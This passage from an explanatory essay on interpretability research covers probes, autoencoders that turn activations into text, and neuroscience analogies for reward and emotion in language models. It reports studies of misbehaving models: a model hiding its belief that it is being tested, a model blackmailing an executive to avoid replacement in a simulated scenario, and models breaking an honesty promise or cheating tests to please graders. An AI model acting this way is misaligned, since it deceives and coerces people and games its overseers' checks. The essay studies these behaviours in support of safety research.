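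Some researchers hoped that the features would be useful even if they were imperfect. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples or wrong labels, where a good dictionary of features ought to help most. The features gave no consistent advantage over strong ordinary methods. A team at Google DeepMind found that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In the same year Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a set of tests called AxBench, and found that prompting a model controlled its behaviour better than sparse autoencoder features did.

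In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* a year-long shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Cammarata objects to dictionaries for a different reason, arguing that researchers don't need to train a second model if the first one's units are already readable. But sparse autoencoders remain in use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and described a version that averages activity over a whole turn of a conversation. The poor results count most against using dictionaries to detect something already known, since a probe trained for that purpose has an obvious advantage. They are weaker evidence against using dictionaries to search for things nobody has thought to look for.

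### Turning activity into text

Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to decompose models fully. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team would shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need for practical tools had grown. Developers often monitor models by reading their written reasoning, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Investigators also need to know what led a model to misbehave. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

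*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector $\hat{h}$. Reinforcement learning trains both to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of a short list of dictionary items. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

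Other tools are closer to linear probes. The Jacobian lens, which the same company introduced in 2026, uses one linear map to read concepts from a middle layer. The map is built by averaging slopes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting the activations into clusters and discarding those that gave poor readings. The slopes come from the same calculus as backpropagation, and the method needs nothing from neuroscience.

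Neuroscience has a precedent for translating activity into sentences. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues decoded stories from the brain scans of people listening to them. An early GPT model proposed next words, a second model predicted the brain activity that each version would produce, and the program kept the versions whose predictions best matched the scan. When a speaker said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced a sentence about someone who had not started learning to drive. Like the natural language autoencoder, this program scores a text by how well it accounts for the recorded activity. But the more obvious common source of the two methods is language models, which both need to write the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their method in terms of autoencoders and language models, so its resemblance to brain decoding looks like convergence.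 Neuroscience's clearest contribution to the method is indirect, through the sparse autoencoders that came before it.

Tang's team could check their decoder against the story each person had heard. Anthropic has no equivalent check, because nobody has a transcript of what a language model represents internally. The training of a natural language autoencoder rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so the two copies could in principle converge on wording that works as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared the descriptions with results from other interpretability methods and from changed prompts. They also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the researchers knew the right answer. AI agents investigating that model did better with the tool than agents without it.

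## Reward, value and emotion inside language models

A tool that translates activations into text may reveal that a model represents its situation as a possible test, but not what the model's goal is. Developers need to know the goal too, because a model aimed at helping and a model aimed only at pleasing its graders can give identical answers until the grading stops. Neuroscientists have studied what drives animals for more than 70 years, and some interpretability researchers now look for similar mechanisms in language models.

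### Wanting, liking and learning

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed dividing reward into parts that can occur separately, so that an animal can pursue something without enjoying it, contrary to what most people assume. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* defines wanting as the motivation to get a reward, liking as the pleasure of receiving it, and learning as the associations and predictions an animal builds from past rewards. Neither wanting nor liking has to be conscious. Rats and people make similar tongue movements when they taste something good, so researchers can measure liking without relying on verbal reports. Dopamine is more involved in wanting, while liking depends on a few small clusters of cells that respond to the brain's own opioids, which are chemicals similar to morphine.

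People with an addiction may keep craving a drug long after it has stopped giving them much pleasure, so wanting can be separated from liking. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge showed this separation in rats. They taught the rats that a cue came just before a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, and the rats learned to retreat from the cue. The team then injected the rats with compounds that imitate the body's signals of a dangerous salt shortage. The rats now eagerly approached the cue, although they had never been short of salt and had never enjoyed this water. A value learned by the TD rule depends only on what followed the cue in the past, so it would have stayed low until the rats tasted the salt in their new state.

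Not everyone accepts such a sharp division. Edmund Rolls argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that genes specify certain goals, and that the same specification makes an animal work for a goal and produces emotion when it reaches that goal. Evolution would then not have to specify the motivation and the emotion separately. But Rolls's theory still distinguishes seeking a reward from receiving it, and neither is the same as predicting it. Finding a prediction of reward in a language model therefore wouldn't show that the model wants or likes anything.

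### What the electrodes did

Much of the early evidence about motivation came from experiments with electrodes implanted in the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received an electrical pulse deep in its brain. Olds and Peter Milner quickly built a device that let the rat trigger the pulses itself, and it worked for them with energy and persistence. Later experiments found that rats would choose stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 report by Robert Heath's group at Tulane University on a similar experiment with a person, a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures who could stimulate himself with a lever and a button.

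Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that the electrodes may have caused little pleasure, although pleasure was the natural explanation. When experimenters delivered the pulses without requiring the rats to do anything, the rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or look after young. Patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges to drink or have sex. The electrodes certainly produced wanting, whether or not it came with pleasure. Scientists could therefore control the behaviour reliably while misunderstanding the state behind it.

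The AI researcher Quintin Pope finds this early success encouraging. Experimenters with crude electrodes and hardly any theory of the brain could redirect what an animal worked for, which makes neural networks look tractable. Researchers also have much better access to an artificial network than Olds and Milner had to a rat's brain.

The reply is that networks match brains only roughly, which is too weak a basis for trusting a powerful system. The experiments also set a low standard for success. Making a rat press a lever is much easier than giving it a goal that it will pursue sensibly in new situations, and a rat that ignores food to get a pulse is a poor model of a well-designed motive. Pope's argument is a fair reason to try to shape what networks pursue, but it can't show that an attempt has worked.

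### Reward from outside

Brains and language models also receive reward in different ways. An animal's food comes from outside, but its dopamine neurons compute and broadcast their signal inside the brain while the animal acts. That signal can change what the animal wants at that moment as well as what it learns. A language model's reward normally comes from a separate program, which scores a finished answer and then adjusts the weights. If two identical copies of a model write the same answer, and the program gives one a reward of 1 and the other 0, their activations while writing are the same. The copies differ only after the program changes their weights.

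When people use the finished model, its weights are usually fixed and no training reward arrives. A model could therefore have learned to act in ways that earned high reward without representing reward anywhere, as Alex Turner argued in 2022. Training may have given it good habits, a goal of its own, or an interest in being scored well, and we can't tell which just from knowing that training used reward.

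Sometimes a model receives rewards during use because they appear in its prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B reinforcement learning problems in this form and found internal signals resembling TD errors. The model was learning about a task described in text, so the result doesn't show that it tracks the reward from its own training.

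Models may also estimate how well they are doing without receiving any reward. But such an estimate does not by itself amount to a motive. Sutton's weather forecaster, for example, can use TD errors to improve a prediction of rain without wanting it to rain.

### "Value neurons"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) make the most direct comparison with the brain's reward circuits. They report that language models contain "value neurons", which represent expected success, and "dopamine neurons", which represent errors in that expectation.

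A "neuron" here is a single number in the vector that each block receives, adds to and passes on, not one of the feed-forward units that Cammarata and others study. This vector has 3,584 numbers in the model that Xu and colleagues damaged, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Each number contains contributions from the token and from every earlier block, so setting one to zero deletes all of them.

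To find the value neurons, the team trained a probe, a small network with one hidden layer, to read the vector at each token and predict whether the model's final answer would be right. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the probe learned by reducing its TD errors. The team then tested the probe on new problems, after the model had read the question but before it began to answer. The probe's score was the probability that it rated a problem the model would solve above one the model would fail, so guessing would score 0.5.

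They next ranked the 3,584 numbers by the total size of the probe's weights on each, and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The score stayed about the same with less than 1% of the numbers left. A few numbers are therefore enough for the prediction, though the rest could carry overlapping versions of the same information.

In one experiment, researchers set the top 1% of value neurons, about 36, to zero in one layer at a time. Without this change, the model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions.

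| Layer | Accuracy with value neurons at zero | Accuracy with a random 1% at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Factual recall barely changed in the layer where the team tested it, so the damage did not simply stop the model from doing anything. But solving a mathematics problem takes more steps than recalling a fact. If some damage gave every step a 5% chance of failure, a one-step task would still succeed 95% of the time, but a 20-step solution only 36% of the time. General damage could therefore ruin mathematics and spare recall, even if it had nothing to do with value. An accuracy of 1.2% also looks more like the result of losing the ability to reason than of losing confidence in answers.

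### Large numbers and unstable selections

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two possible confounds. One is that some of the selected numbers may be unusually large, and zeroing a large number changes all the others after normalization, whatever the large number represented. For example, the vector (10, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of about 5.1, so RMSNorm turns each 1 into about 0.2. If a researcher sets the 10 to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and each 1 becomes about 1.15, nearly six times as large as before.

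The team tested this by zeroing four kinds of outlier that earlier studies had found in language models. In layer 2, zeroing the most harmful of the four to remove lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 9.4 points, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the drops were 11.4 and 40.2 points. Known outliers therefore don't explain most of the effect in that layer. A stricter control would match the value neurons for size and influence in every layer, especially layer 5, where accuracy collapsed.

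The other confound is that the selection may be unstable. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and a probe trained on another set of attempts might pick out different numbers. Nell Watson has since run an independent, preregistered replication, which Xu and colleagues say improved their understanding of the results.

Some evidence suggests that value neurons stay partly the same between versions of a model. The team compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that others had made from it by reinforcement learning. At a cut-off of 1%, which gives 36 value neurons per model, the original shared about 16 with each descendant. That is 28 to 29% of the two sets combined, against 0.5% expected by chance. The overlap suggests that much of the "reward subsystem" existed before these models received any reward for solving problems.

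### Confidence, difficulty and "dopamine"

Even a stable set of value neurons might mostly measure how hard a question looks. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the value-neuron probe scored 0.67 before the answer began, higher than the 0.62 for question length alone. But for one small model on MATH500, question length scored higher, at 0.77 to the probe's 0.71. The probe scored mostly above 0.8 when it read the vector at the end of an answer, but by then the model also had its own reasoning to use.

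For the "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the TD error for each paragraph of an answer. Their example is neuron 1,517 in layer 5 of a larger Qwen model. Its activation peaks when the model finds the key step in a problem that had seemed too hard, and dips when the model makes a mistake in a problem that had seemed easy. The average relationship is modest, however. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.28 across layers, using the best of the four thresholds the team tried for selecting which errors to include.

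Whatever we call the signal, the probe is still useful for telling whether an argument has just improved. The team had models write four versions of each next paragraph and keep the one the probe rated highest. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3% of MATH500, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for the best of the other methods.

The dopamine label adds less, because dopamine in an animal helps to change synapses and energise behaviour, and nobody has shown that these numbers do either. Xu and colleagues found that zeroing the top 20% of value neurons disturbed the pattern of number 1,517 much more than zeroing a random 20%. But losing even 1% of the value neurons severely damages reasoning, so most later activity would probably change too. They accept that their terms describe an analogy in computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence. On their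 evidence, the selected numbers are causally relevant to solving mathematics problems, but could serve to estimate difficulty, track progress or carry something else that reasoning needs.

### What would show a motive

In these experiments a correct answer always earned the reward, so the results could not distinguish confidence from expected reward. An experimenter could separate them by offering a model two problems, an easy one it solves 90% of the time for 1 point and a hard one it solves 30% of the time for 10 points. The hard problem has the higher expected reward, 3 points against 0.9, even though confidence is higher for the easy one. A signal that was higher for the hard problem would be an estimate of reward and not just of the chance of success.

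To count as a motive, a signal must drive behavior as well as estimate value. Olds and Milner's rats chose the electrical pulses, worked for them and gave up other things to get them. An equivalent test in a language model would raise the signal for one option and check whether the model then chooses that option, finds a new route when the usual one is blocked, and sacrifices some of another goal it normally pursues. The model's general abilities would have to stay intact. Zeroing the signal can't provide this evidence, because a model that has lost the ability to do mathematics fails whether or not it has a motive to succeed.

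Liking is harder to test in a language model. A newborn's facial reaction to sugar is evidence of liking because nobody taught it to the baby. A language model is trained on many descriptions of pleasure, so its statements of enjoyment could be imitation, and there is no agreed substitute for the facial reaction.

### A direction for success and failure

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, come closer to manipulating something like a motive. To see what reward does to a model when the task carries no emotional meaning, they built a maze out of emoji, such as a ruler, a card index and a receipt. At each step a model could move in one of four directions. They rewarded models for reaching one kind of tile, punished them for reaching another and did neither for the third.

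After training, the team compared each model's average activations before choices that led to rewarded, punished and neutral tiles. This gave a reward direction and a punishment direction, which were almost opposite. The team then added these directions to the models' activations on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment direction made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse more requests and repeatedly abandon their lines of reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Swapping which emoji earned the reward gave the same results, so the effects didn't depend on a hidden association with rulers.

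The directions also distinguished right from wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions in models that had not been trained on the maze, including ones that had only learned to predict text. As expected, they did not distinguish good tiles from bad in those models. The difference between right and wrong answers held among answers that the model gave with similar confidence, so the directions seem to represent more than confidence. Han and colleagues conclude that maze training used an existing representation of whether things are going well or badly for the model, given its goals. They call this "functional welfare" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

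The effects largely persisted when the team used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples without reward, even though the paper's title attributes them to reinforcement learning. So this direction isn't specific to reward in the way that a dopamine signal would be. Learning which outcomes count as success seems to be enough to recruit it.

The tests also do not show what the model wants, because they measured how it talked, doubted, reconsidered and refused, but not whether it would work to obtain anything. Han suspects that the trained models did not come to like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team has not studied this rigorously. If so, the models learned which tile to reach in the maze without developing a lasting preference for it.

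A blog post, *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms*, points out that the direction mixes the model's recognition that a task is going badly with its reaction of gloom, doubt and refusal. Pushing a failing model towards the "success" end might reduce the gloom by making the model unable to notice its mistakes. The post therefore recommends that any attempt to improve a model's functional welfare should shift several behaviours together and test whether the model can still tell when it is failing. The distinction resembles the one between learning and liking. The animal research is useful here because it suggests looking for separate systems where a single measurement finds one.

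### Emotion concepts and what they cause

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories for each. To get one direction per emotion, they averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text.

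The directions respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. When a user reported taking a safe dose of a painkiller and feeling great, activation along the "terrified" direction stayed low in the model's later layers. It rose when the team changed one digit to make the dose life-threatening. The directions also differ mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions are, as human ratings of emotions do. The team doesn't find this surprising, since a simple analysis of the emotion words might give a similar arrangement.

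Their preference tests resemble the test for a motive. They listed 64 activities, such as being trusted with something important or helping someone to cheat elderly people, and asked the model to choose one from every pair. From its choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high, with a correlation of 0.71, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. For half of the activities, the team then added these directions while the model read about them. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

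This is better evidence than zeroing, because the model kept working and its choices moved in the predicted direction. Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift closely followed the original correlation. But the choices were statements about imagined activities, and the model didn't have to give anything up to make them. Adding "blissful" might also change what the activity seems to be, rather than how much the model values it.

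In a second experiment, the model acts as an email assistant in a simulated job and learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs of one such scenario. Adding the "desperate" direction substantially raised that rate, and adding "calm" sharply reduced it. Strongly subtracting "calm" often made the model tell the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing him.

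These directions influence behaviour, but they follow whichever emotion matters for the words the model is about to write, rather than a lasting mood. The model uses the same directions for any speaker, including the user and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state with a separate probe, trained on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83% of test cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and the passages it picked out had little emotional content. The team concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

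A model could still keep track of an emotion over a conversation by using attention to look back at earlier words. In an animal, by contrast, continuous neural activity can sustain hunger or fear after the cause has gone. A researcher who expected the animal mechanism in a model would look for a persistent signal and, on present evidence, not find one, even though emotion concepts do affect the model's behavior.

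### Learning from human text

The simplest explanation for these emotion concepts is that language models learn to predict human writing. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a network that represents these emotions will predict the next word better. When developers later train the model to play an assistant, it can apply what it learned about people to that character, even if nobody intended the assistant to act on emotions.

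This explanation doesn't require the network's design to resemble the brain. It explains why the directions apply to any speaker and why their arrangement matches human ratings. It also fits Han and colleagues' finding that their welfare direction exists in models trained only on text, and the overlap between Xu and colleagues' value neurons before and after reinforcement learning. Estimates of success could also come from text, since written solutions contain many clues to whether an argument is going well, such as "wait, that can't be right". If text is the source, a network that has only played backgammon should have an estimate of who is winning but nothing like the "desperate" direction.

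Learning from text also changes which findings about people might carry over to a model. A model can pick up psychological patterns that writers describe, such as desperate people taking extreme measures, but it can learn about dopamine cells or opioid receptors only as subject matter. It will learn emotions as people write about them, including the mistakes. If thrillers exaggerate how often cornered people turn to blackmail, a model may exaggerate it too.

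### Measuring reward-seeking from behaviour

Researchers can also investigate a model's motives without looking for brain-like parts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores a model's output, in training, testing or use. The team calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents a grader and its beliefs about that grader guide its behaviour, so merely having habits that once earned reward doesn't count.

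The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy shows a behaviour $f$, the effect is

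$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader favours } f) - R(\text{grader opposes } f)$$

where the developers or users always want the opposite of what the grader wants. This opposition is essential. In early trials with only one party's preferences in the documents, models tended to assume that the others agreed, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please anyone. The team trained the beliefs in, instead of stating them in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a stated preference as a test.

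They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promised its supervisor to be honest and could then finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. On coding tasks, the team tested style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly chose the grader's preference as training went on, but their choices changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and European law. It is therefore unlikely that the later versions had simply become more impressionable.

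The team validated the method by training models to please a particular party and checking that it could identify which one. They also applied it to an open model, gpt-oss-120b. After this model learned to cheat on tests for reward during training, its average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points.

These results apply to the tasks the team chose and to unreleased versions of o3. The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might treat approval as an end in itself, or it might seek approval to avoid being modified. But the experiment meets the main requirement for evidence of a motive, because the team changed what the model believed would be rewarded, kept the alternative in conflict with it, and observed the model's choice. Similarly, in their salt experiment, Mike Robinson and Berridge changed the rats' internal state and watched the same cue become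 attractive. The similarity is in experimental design and doesn't depend on o3 having anything that resembles dopamine.

The method also avoids the problem that a model receives no training reward in use. The model can still respond to its beliefs about reward, because those beliefs stay in its weights after training ends.

Some evidence about graders now also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic also used linear probes to show that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. Steering against that model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The change in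 behaviour is more informative, because general damage to the model could also lower reward. Anthropic's probing and steering didn't depend on finding a counterpart to any cell in the brain.
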